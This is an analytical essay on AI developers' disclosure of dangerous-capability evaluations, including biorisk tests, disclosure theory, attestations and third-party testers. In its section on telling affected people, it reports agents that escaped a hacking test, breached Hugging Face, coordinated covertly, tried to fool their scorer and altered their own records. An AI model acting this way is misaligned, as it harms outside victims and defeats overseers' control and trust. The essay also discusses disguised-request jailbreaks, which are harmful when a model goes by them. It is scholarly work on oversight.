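In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic was testing its models for this danger with the US government. A month earlier, President Biden had asked several agencies, including the Energy Department, in a memorandum to run classified safety tests of AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of that department responsible for nuclear weapons, ran the pilot tests with Anthropic. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings from the pilot,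 "given the nature of this work".

The partners later found that they could publish a good deal. According to Anthropic, the agency's staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then began developing safeguards with the company. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* describes the result, a filter that looks for worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built the filter from the agency's list of warning signs and tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, and the agency checked whether its classifications were correct. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

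Secrecy can thus justify withholding the questions, the answers and the model's responses, and perhaps the score if the government objects, but not hiding that a test took place, who ran it or what the developer did in response. It also does not apply to subjects that no government has classified, which include most fraud. The two sides may also have other reasons to be discreet. Axios noted that AI companies were racing to win government contracts, and a company may not want to embarrass a customer.

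### How to recognise a pretext

A company can have both a sound reason and a self-serving motive for withholding an evaluation. Outsiders can seldom see the motive, but they can check whether the reason fits what the company has withheld.

Readers can most easily check whether a developer's reason justifies withholding the score or only the questions. A developer that cites contamination needs another reason to withhold the score and the human baseline. Similarly, a developer that cites a trade secret about elicitation needs another reason to withhold the number of questions in the test.

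It also helps to compare how a developer treats good and bad results. MLCommons withheld each model's results on individual hazards because its samples were small and its automatic marking was not yet accurate enough to support proper margins of error. It did this for all eight models and every hazard, whatever the result. If a developer publishes full figures when a test finds no uplift, but only a vague sentence when a similar test finds some, it can't cite contamination as the reason, because contamination would affect both tests equally. Danger can partly justify the difference, since the details of a successful attack may help criminals more than those of a failed one, but it rarely justifies withholding the score.

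Anthropic and Google cited security for withholding some information from the 2025 index, yet both disclosed how they protect their models from theft, where one might expect more secrecy. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. The two companies' other refusals may still have been justified, because some details are more sensitive than others. But a developer that cites security should explain how an attacker could use the specific detail it withholds.

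Most sound reasons for withholding eventually stop applying, and a developer acting in good faith should be able to say when. The table also shows which reasons developers or testers have stated and which critics infer.

| Reason | Stated or inferred | When it stops justifying secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Stated | When the developer stops using the test |
| Unrepaired weakness | Stated | When the developer repairs it, unless the same attack works on other models |
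| Trade secrets | Stated | When competitors already know the method |
| Alerting competitors to a new model | Stated by researchers, some of them employed by developers | When the developer releases the model |
| Lawsuits and bad publicity | Inferred | It never justifies hiding a result |
| Lack of time | Stated | On a date the developer can announce at release |
| Contracts | Stated | When the contract ends or the other party agrees to publication |
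| State secrecy | Stated | When the government declassifies the material |

A developer's reason for withholding is most convincing when the developer gives it before running the test, without knowing whether the result will be embarrassing. For example, the developer could announce that it will publish the score, the number of attempts and the human baseline for every test, and withhold only the questions. If a score is then missing from the model report, readers will know that the developer changed its mind, and they can ask why.

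## What is gained by disclosing?

Advocates argue that disclosing evaluations lets outsiders correct mistakes, gives governments and defenders time to prepare, makes selective reporting harder, and warns people whom a test has put at risk. Outsiders have clearly corrected mistakes, but the evidence that published scores helped anyone outside a company prepare is much weaker.

### Correcting mistakes

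In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and rated its chemical and biological risk "medium", concluding that the model could help experts plan an attack but could not coach a novice through the laboratory work. The distinction mattered because, under OpenAI's policy at the time, a "high" rating would have delayed the release until new safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI was developing a laboratory trial to study the question directly, but released the model before the trial had finished, relying instead on three multiple-choice tests.

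Luca Righetti, who later co-wrote the STREAM reporting standard, examined those tests that autumn. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Righetti (2024) argued that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. OpenAI had published no human scores for comparison, so he looked for them in the papers that introduced the tests.

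| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Did the model clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 81% | About 79%, with Google | No, it matched the experts |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 69%, for a near-final version | Unpublished | Nobody outside could tell |
| Planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA | 39%, for a near-final version | 60%, with specialised software | It fell well short, but the test has little to do with hands-on work |

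Righetti concluded that the published tests couldn't show whether o1-preview was dangerous, and he doubted that OpenAI knew.

That December, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) filled several of the gaps. OpenAI had rewritten 108 of the questions about laboratory procedures so that models had to answer in their own words, and 19 scientists with PhDs had taken the new version. Every model scored below the scientists' median of 42%. OpenAI also added BioLP-Bench, another troubleshooting test, which Righetti had suggested. For the test of unwritten know-how, OpenAI now reported that the median expert got 57% and that the answers most experts chose would have earned 80%. Every model beat the median expert, so Righetti had been right to suspect that 69% might already be an expert score.

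OpenAI did not mention Righetti in its section on biology, and it may have recruited the scientists before he published, so it is not certain that he caused the changes. It still reported scores from a near-final version of the model, which was one of his complaints. It also kept the "medium" rating, arguing as before that a model cannot replace hands-on skill. By Righetti's standard, the new results did not establish this. The models had beaten the median expert on one test, and o1 had scored within about five points of the experts' 38% average on BioLP-Bench.

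Even that average was less impressive than it looked. The creator of BioLP-Bench explained in the comments below Righetti's article that he could only afford graduate students as his experts, whereas the test of laboratory procedures had used scientists with PhDs. The phrase "average expert baseline" in OpenAI's report did not make this clear.

Two broader reviews followed in June 2025. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, compared eight developers for Epoch AI, a research organisation. They found Anthropic the most thorough, with ten biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3. But they could not make sense of one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. In a trial of planning a biological attack, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold at five times that score.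 That is 125%, which would be impossible if the scale stopped at 100%, and Anthropic had not said where it stopped. Anthropic could have stated the range in one sentence without helping an attacker.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic got from their results to their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of its four biology tests. OpenAI nevertheless placed it only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and didn't explain why it judged that the model hadn't crossed that threshold.

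He also collected cases in which a different way of running a test transformed the result. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model was still not dangerous, according to Stein-Perlman, but Meta's argument for its safety had collapsed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a plain success rate, and each attempt were independent, eight attempts would be enough to explain the difference:

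Chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73

These examples support the objection that a detailed report can give false reassurance. A reader who saw the original 5% would have felt safer than one who saw no number. But the remedy was more disclosure, because other researchers could repeat the test only if they knew what it contained. A bare statement that the model was safe would have given the same false reassurance and left researchers with nothing to check.

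The public benefits from technical detail if a few competent people read it, which answers another objection, that the public cannot use it. Most people will never read an appendix on virology, just as most patients never read the trial of a drug they take. Righetti wrote in a personal capacity and mainly needed the published scores and the original papers. His two questions are also simple enough for a journalist or a legislator to put to a developer.

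Whether developers learn from their critics is less certain. Ho and Berg found that the biology section for o3 was substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini, so OpenAI's reporting had become less detailed in at least one respect. Later that summer, OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gave expert scores for several biology tests and used the harder format of the virology test. It also gave the score that would cause concern on a new troubleshooting test, which was that of an expert at the 80th percentile.

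The developers' conclusions changed too. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, August 2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now accepted that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Criticism doesn't fully explain the change, because the models had improved and Anthropic had already taken this position in May. The change makes safeguard tests more important, because a developer that no longer claims its model is harmless has to show that its safeguards work. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence of this, while Google DeepMind had published almost none.

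### Time to prepare

McCaslin and colleagues argue that evaluation results help outsiders foresee dangerous capabilities and build defences in time. A series of results is especially useful for this. Ho and Berg plotted scores on public biology tests and found that models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but clearly above them on most tests two years later, a change that people responsible for biological security could have followed as it happened.

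Developers can also publish forecasts. According to Righetti, Anthropic found that Claude 3 triggered none of the company's hardest tests for weapons, but estimated a 30% chance that the model would trigger at least one within three months, as people learnt to get more out of it. An official who saw the test result without the forecast might have postponed work that the forecast showed was urgent.

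The value of a warning depends on how long the defence takes. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* in June 2025 that OpenAI expected its next generation of models to increase the risk of biological weapons significantly. About ten weeks later, OpenAI was among the four developers on Stein-Perlman's list. Ten weeks may be enough to improve a filter on a model's answers, but a government would struggle to write new rules on DNA orders in that time, and nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine.

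Defenders can also seldom learn what to fix from a published score. When evaluation results have led to a specific defence, the people who needed those results often received them privately. American officials, for example, worked privately with Anthropic on the nuclear filter described in the previous section. In July 2026, OpenAI learnt that its models had found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that many companies use to store software packages. OpenAI told the program's maker, which could then prepare a fix for all its customers.

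Public disclosure helped defenders in a different way that month. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the company published an account within days. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards had blocked it because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they could run on their own computers and have it ready before an attack. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities. The attacking agents had turned out to be OpenAI's own, which gave it an unusually strong motive to help.

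These cases are good evidence that defenders act on a specific warning. The argument for publishing scores relies on a weaker inference, that officials and security teams will start work sooner if they can see a danger growing. That seems likely, but none of the cases demonstrates it.

### Selective reporting

A developer that decides after a test which results to publish can mislead readers without printing a false number. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 30% of attempts. In a batch of ten attempts, it has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once. If the developer runs three batches and publishes only the lowest result, the chance that the published batch shows at most one success rises to 38%. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many batches the developer ran.

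Other industries show how far companies may go to hide unfavourable results. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, exposing many patients to a risk of heart disease. They also cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests with software that recognised when a diesel car was being officially tested and reduced its emissions until the test was over.

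Disclosure protects the public from a company that leaves out results, but catching a company that rigs its tests requires outsiders who can run their own. If Merck had had to publish all its data promptly, doctors could have seen the danger sooner. More figures from Volkswagen would also have been false, and researchers exposed the company by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road.

Both companies set out to deceive, and nothing comparable is known about the gaps in AI developers' reports on biological risk. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, because a model's performance is hard to measure. A reader who trusted Google's announcement of its PaLM model, for instance, would have overrated the model, partly because PaLM often got worse when users asked it to reason step by step, a technique that improves most models. A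 demand for complete data is also easier to defend in medicine, because pharmaceutical companies can publish trial data without teaching anyone to make a weapon.

In one respect, though, disclosure matters more for AI than the comparison with Vioxx suggests. Vioxx harmed the people who took it, and epidemiologists could count their heart attacks whether or not Merck cooperated. If a model makes a biological attack slightly more likely, test results may be the only evidence of that before an attack happens.

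### What silence reveals

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, in theory, companies can be led to disclose bad news even when no law requires it, because sceptical customers assume the worst of a seller who stays silent.

Imagine three developers that have run the same test of how dangerous their models are. Developer A scored 20 out of 100, B scored 50 and C scored 80. Customers prefer a low score. They know the three scores, but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, customers treat each developer as if it had scored the average, 50. A does better by publishing its 20. Customers then know that the two silent developers average 65, so B publishes its 50. Now only C is silent, and it gains nothing by hiding its result because everybody can infer that it scored 80.

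This doesn't always work, so people still need to demand disclosure. It depends on customers knowing that each developer has an undisclosed result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that firms can withhold bad news when investors aren't sure whether they have any information to disclose.

Suppose that each developer has an even chance of having run the test, and that scores of 20, 50 and 80 are equally likely. Customers expect 50, on average, from a developer that ran no test. If developers with a 20 or a 50 publish and those with an 80 stay silent, then for every developer hiding an 80, three others are silent because they have no result. The expected score of a silent developer is

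(3 × 50 + 80) ÷ 4 = 57.5

A developer with a score of 80 therefore looks much safer if it publishes nothing. One with a score of 50 still prefers to publish, so disclosure spreads to some developers but not all.

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no public information on whether four of the eight developers they examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had tested for biological risk. If each developer stated whether it had run a test, customers could distrust those that had run one but not published the result. Some developers might then avoid testing so that they could truthfully report having no result, but they would have to admit that they hadn't tested.

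Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that secrecy can also survive when disclosure is costly. In the earlier example of three developers that everyone knows have run the test, suppose publishing hurts each of them as much as 20 extra points of danger would. A still publishes, because it is much better off with a score of 20 and a cost of 20 than as one of the silent group. If B published, its score of 50 plus the cost would total 70, but if it stays silent with C, customers treat it as a 65. B therefore stays silent, even though its result is better than customers assume.

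One drawback of disclosure is that bad publicity falls on the developers that publish. Righetti acknowledged that he could examine OpenAI's tests only because OpenAI had published so much, and that other companies revealed much less. So the objection that disclosure punishes honest developers is partly right.

Reviewers can reduce the penalty for disclosing by also grading developers that disclose nothing. Ho and Berg marked a cross against each model whose developer had reported no biological evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with "industry-leading transparency" and solid evaluations of some dangerous capabilities, while criticising the company's weakened commitments. A good grade probably matters less to a company than a lawsuit or a lost customer, but reviewers who criticise only what developers publish give them a reason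 to publish less.

The theory also assumes that a low danger score is good news for the developer. That is doubtful for hacking. A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for a company's own security team, so a developer might be glad to advertise a high score. Customers don't want safeguards that fail, so the developer should have a stronger incentive to hide bad results from tests of its safeguards.

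### Telling the people affected

An evaluation can harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes most of these events, and the two companies' statements describe the rest.

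| Date | Who disclosed | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents of unknown origin had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models had carried out the attack during an internal evaluation |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also entered four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other evaluations |
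| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical account of the attack, with code and evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI | The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report on its own investigation |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations | A 91-page analysis of how and why the agents did it |

Hugging Face's first notice was useful even though the company did not know whose agents they were. The company reported the attack to the police and told users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It also promised to contact anyone whose data had been affected. People at risk need this kind of information immediately, and they can act on it long before investigators finish.

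OpenAI admitted responsibility quickly, one day after finding the evidence. But the attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own models until 20 July. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer worried about its data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learnt that its models were responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

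The early statements gave a more flattering impression than the later ones. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. An internal alert did go off on 19 July, but three days earlier Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's August findings, the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI conceded that some could have led it to respond sooner.

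Independent investigators from METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI had described agents so fixed on solving the test that they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. The investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that they could already produce answers to any task. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. Some also altered the records of their own actions. These findings change what other developers should do, because locking up an answer key would not have removed the main motive, and agents may have edited the records a developer relies on.

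The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models used unauthorised channels and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

The investigators' independence had limits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclose that they worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and covered events only up to 13 July. OpenAI could redact their text, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that OpenAI could also have ended the arrangement, or refused to invite them back, if it disliked what they wrote. This is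 a fair reason for caution about what the investigators might have left out, but a weaker reason to doubt what they published, since their account of hundreds of agents cheating and covering their tracks reflects badly on OpenAI.

Forlini notes that OpenAI has still not published the prompt it gave the agents, and that its report contains no code and fewer technical specifics than Hugging Face's. Without the prompt, outsiders can't judge whether the instructions encouraged the models to go so far. ExploitGym supplies standard prompts that developers may use or adapt, so publishing OpenAI's version would probably do little to help an attacker. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the prompt.

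Developers other than OpenAI also have incidents to report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped test environments, faked results or acted against their users' wishes. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

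The theory of unravelling is hard to apply to incidents, because outsiders usually don't know that there is anything to disclose. Hugging Face could report the intrusion first only because its own AI-based monitoring had helped it notice. The owners of the other accounts had to rely on OpenAI to find the traces and tell them. For a victim without a good security team, a developer's promise to disclose is little help unless the developer also monitors its models closely enough to know what they have done.

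## Can outsiders check a result without seeing the dangerous parts?

Outsiders seldom check a developer's test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The collection covers benchmarks of all kinds, and differences in how people ran the tests could explain many of the gaps. Still, a reader who has only the developer's score has good reason to want one from another organisation.

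Researchers would normally get that second number by repeating the test. This is difficult when the questions could help somebody make a pathogen, so evaluators have turned to showing the details to fewer people, having a trusted party vouch for them, publishing a sample, or letting outsiders run their own tests. The public still has to trust somebody under all of these methods, but not always the developer.

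### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers, according to who may see it. For some items, the tier depends on the test results.

| Tier | Who sees it | Items that normally stay in this tier | Items that may move, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, general method, full methods and results for public benchmarks, participants' background, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
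| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation, general account of elicitation |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators and government agencies | Training data, private test sets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

Suppose testers find a prompt that makes an unreleased model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. They would give the prompt and the model's name only to people who can act on them, chiefly the developer. They could immediately tell a trusted network that such a weakness exists, as long as they didn't reveal the model or the method. Once the developer had fixed the weakness, or after a preset period such as 12 months, the testers could share the rest more widely.

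Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends similar audiences but makes openness the default, whereas the Forum wants evaluators to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that it is safe. If a test set is too dangerous to publish, the Canadian department wants evaluators to explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps to supply invented examples.

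The presumption matters most when nobody knows whether a detail is dangerous. The Forum would share the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keep them private. Hong and colleagues published the methods of their laboratory trial with novices, so readers could work out for themselves that it was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Under the Forum's tiers, readers would still have learnt that the trial had limited statistical power, but they would have had to trust the researchers about much of the rest.

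Sharing details with trusted people also requires a channel, which American officials never created for the bird flu papers. Governments have begun to build one for AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) connects evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, and the Canadian department considers its members suitable to receive details of jailbreaks. But the public gains little if an expert who finds a serious flaw in a test isn't allowed to mention it.

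### When a dangerous result brings less detail

Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, researchers can publish little about a model that has crossed a danger threshold. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. Earlier sections explained why each policy is sensible.

If developers publish long reports on harmless models and short ones on dangerous models, anybody can guess the result from the length of the report. A short report protects the details but doesn't reduce the attention hazard. The developer also decides which side of the threshold its model falls on. Outsiders need the most detail about borderline judgments, such as OpenAI's view that o3 was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

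A developer that admits its model has a dangerous ability may still release it because, it says, the safeguards work. This reassuring claim deserves as much scrutiny as a claim that the model is harmless. A better rule would be to publish the most evidence about whichever claim the release depends on. For safeguards, that would include how often red-teamers got past them.

Developers can still publish a good deal about a model that crosses a capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI explained that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company published a model report on the same day, 3 September. Six days later, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra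 System Card* (2026) to add, among other things, that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable.

Irregular, an outside security company, also published results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reporting substantial improvement on easy, medium and hard challenges but no success on the hardest. Some of its tests use current, off-the-shelf products with no planted weakness, so a successful attack may reveal a flaw that criminals could use. Irregular could publish the success rates without describing any such flaw.

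OpenAI had more to gain from advertising Astra's skill at finding software flaws than it would from advertising skill with biological viruses. But outside testers continued to publish how OpenAI's strongest models scored against human experts, even after the company accepted in 2025 that those models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

### Vouching for details the public cannot see

Under McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard, a developer can omit a detail it considers too dangerous to publish from its model report without losing marks, if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute. The report must confirm that the developer shared that particular detail and include an attestation, which is a statement from the party that saw it. Developers can use this procedure for any detail they reasonably believe the public should not see.

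Reed and colleagues could not tell from the model report what Anthropic's 33 private questions about biological weapons required. An institute could have read the questions and the marking scheme and explained the requirements in a two-sentence attestation, without revealing anything about weapons.

Developers can reduce the need for attestations by redacting carefully. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the name of a pathogen and more than 1,000 words of a high-scoring answer. Readers can still see that the question requires a detailed laboratory protocol, with safety precautions and a way to verify the result. The example also lists the question's difficulty as the 54th percentile, so readers know that the developer has not picked an unusually hard one.

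From an attestation, readers learn that a hidden detail exists and fits the developer's description. They don't learn whether the test is sound, because STREAM grades only the reporting. To judge the attestation, they also need to know how long the signatory had for the review, whether it had the right expertise and who paid it. A rushed reviewer with no virology expertise could honestly confirm that 40 questions concern virology without noticing that the answer key is wrong for half of them.

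A more serious weakness is that the attestation appears in the developer's own report. If an institute reads the questions and refuses to vouch for them, the developer can leave out the attestation, accept a lower STREAM score and never mention that it asked. The institute could prevent this by agreeing to read the material only if it may publish its own statement, favourable or not.

METR and Redwood Research did something close to this when they published their own report on the Hugging Face attack and said whether OpenAI's redactions affected its conclusions.

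### Publishing part of a test

Researchers can also publish enough of a test to show what it is like. Three biology benchmarks from 2026 do this in different ways.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents refuse dangerous work without also refusing ordinary research. It used 61 tasks based on published science and 46 fictional requests with a concealed hazard. The researchers published one task of each kind and restricted access to the other 105. Readers can see from the published examples how a request looks routine until the agent inspects an attached file.

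Readers cannot verify the main finding, that most systems refused legitimate tasks at least as often as dangerous ones. This is alarming only if the 46 fictional requests are dangerous and a competent agent could recognize that. The researchers had 14 experts write the tasks and reviewed them internally, which is reassuring, but outsiders can see only one of the 46, which the researchers chose.

Liu and colleagues withheld much less of ABC-Bench. They omitted the prompt for one of its three tasks, in which an agent tries to get DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks, but published the tools the agents had, the scoring criteria and human experts' scores. An outsider can therefore judge what the task measures, but not whether the prompt is clear or fair.

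However, one of the paper's reasons for considering the benchmark safe to publish does not apply to its most sensitive task. The paper argues that publication is acceptable partly because the tasks test abilities already documented in public literature, but it says elsewhere that the task of evading the checks has no published protocol. The lack of a published protocol also strengthens the case for withholding the prompt.

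*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) measured how much dangerous detail models reveal when a user disguises a request. Its 480 prompts combine 24 scenarios with four kinds of disguise and five wordings of each. The public descriptions replace sensitive organisms, materials and quantities with abstract placeholders. The share of responses containing specific technical detail ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.0% for Qwen 3.7 Max. An expert could fill in the placeholders and check whether the resulting scenarios produce the same ranking, but could not reproduce the exact percentages.

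Placeholders remove the dangerous biology but leave the disguises intact, and the paper reports which kind of disguise worked best. The Canadian department advises evaluators to keep anything that could help people misuse a model out of public reports. Zhu and colleagues' disguises are generic enough that an attacker probably gains little from knowing which kind worked best. Still, someone who checks a redacted test for biological hazards should also check whether readers could learn from it how to get past a model's safeguards.

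### Commitments and delayed release

A sample is more convincing if the developer could not have chosen it to look good. Cryptographic commitments can help ensure this. They rely on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, 64 in the case of the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

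Before running a test, the developer puts the questions, the answer key and its danger threshold in a file, adds a long random string and publishes the hash:

Commitment = hash(random string + file)

Afterwards, the developer gives the file and the random string to an auditor, who calculates the hash again. If the hashes match, the developer has not changed the threshold since it saw the score. The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if the file contained only a whole-number threshold between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

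A developer could also hash each question separately, publish all the hashes, and let an auditor choose which questions to see. Suppose that 10 out of 100 questions don't fit the developer's description. If the auditor draws 10 at random, the chance that she finds at least one of them is

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 67%

If she draws 20, it rises to about 90%. She can read the questions in private, so the dangerous ones stay secret, but the developer can't steer her towards the best ones.

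A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed. The file may have contained false results from the start. The developer could also commit to thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70% in separate files, then open only the one that suits its results. A public register that numbered every commitment would reveal that the other files exist, but not whether the results are true.

More advanced tools could let outsiders verify more. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a particular model got a particular score without revealing the model or the test. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, could run a tester's questions on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, think such tools could give evaluators deeper access,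 but only once they handle large computations more efficiently and are easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

Commitments also work well with delayed release. A developer can publish the hash on release day and the file later, and readers can use the hash to check that the file is the original. How long the developer should wait depends on the danger. If it kept questions private to avoid contamination, it can publish them once it stops using them, but correct answers about a pathogen may never become safe to publish. A fixed delay, such as the Forum's 12 months, is also risky for models with public weights, because people may still be running unrepaired copies when the delay ends.

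Details disclosed a year late can't help anyone challenge the decision to release a model, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The main value of late disclosure is that staff who know outsiders will eventually read the file have a reason to write it carefully.

### Tests run by outsiders

An outside organisation can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) acknowledges that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and supply expertise that a developer lacks. OpenAI's model report on GPT-5.5 has separate sections for biological tests by SecureBio and by CAISI, a US government centre. SecureBio also published its own report, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's summary.

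SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filters for biology questions turned off. The newer version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any human expert who had taken it. Three specialists also questioned the models for about 22 hours in total. SecureBio published scores, margins of error and refusal rates, and described each test without printing the questions.

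In a test of protein design, the model sometimes refused a request and then gave a correct answer anyway. SecureBio quoted one such response but replaced the dangerous objective and the answers with bracketed descriptions, so readers can see exactly how the refusal failed without learning anything about the design.

SecureBio also explained what it could not establish. The model refused so many of the protein design tasks that the remaining results were hard to interpret, and SecureBio had not systematically tried to jailbreak it. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied a version of the newer model without trained refusals. When asked to get DNA orders past safety checks, the normal version refused outright, while the version without refusals reliably found a known but inconvenient way past a commercial check and got the highest score SecureBio had recorded.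 SecureBio would have learnt nothing about this ability if OpenAI had supplied only the normal version.

SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations. Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. A tester that publishes a result like this is clearly doing more than endorsing its client's product. Testing after release also gives some protection against developers giving testers a specially prepared model.

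Even an honest developer may change a model after outsiders have tested it. The April version of GPT-5.5 scored 53% on a test of rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio's later summary says Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. Further training or different settings could explain the difference between the two GPT-5.5 scores. A pre-release result is therefore evidence about one version under one set of conditions, and readers need to know which version and conditions were tested.

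### Rules for independent testers

SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it helped develop as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1 as setting minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the system. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio explains how it applies the standard. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. It asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts no funding for other assessments. It never takes money that depends on the result, and it discloses the funding arrangement in either case.

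Developers can read SecureBio's reports before publication and identify confidential business information for it to redact, but they cannot hide poor performance. SecureBio also withholds dangerous material and tells readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions. To decide what is dangerous, it consults outside experts or uses BioTIER, its collection of biology prompts sorted by whether models should answer them. This approach is better than citing safety in general terms, because a developer or another expert can dispute whether a specific detail should be withheld.

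SecureBio also guards against developers that train models on its tests. It keeps some tasks private and compares each model's scores on them with its scores on tasks that SecureBio has shared. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, it may have been trained on them. SecureBio gives developers only overall scores, so they can't identify individual questions to train on.

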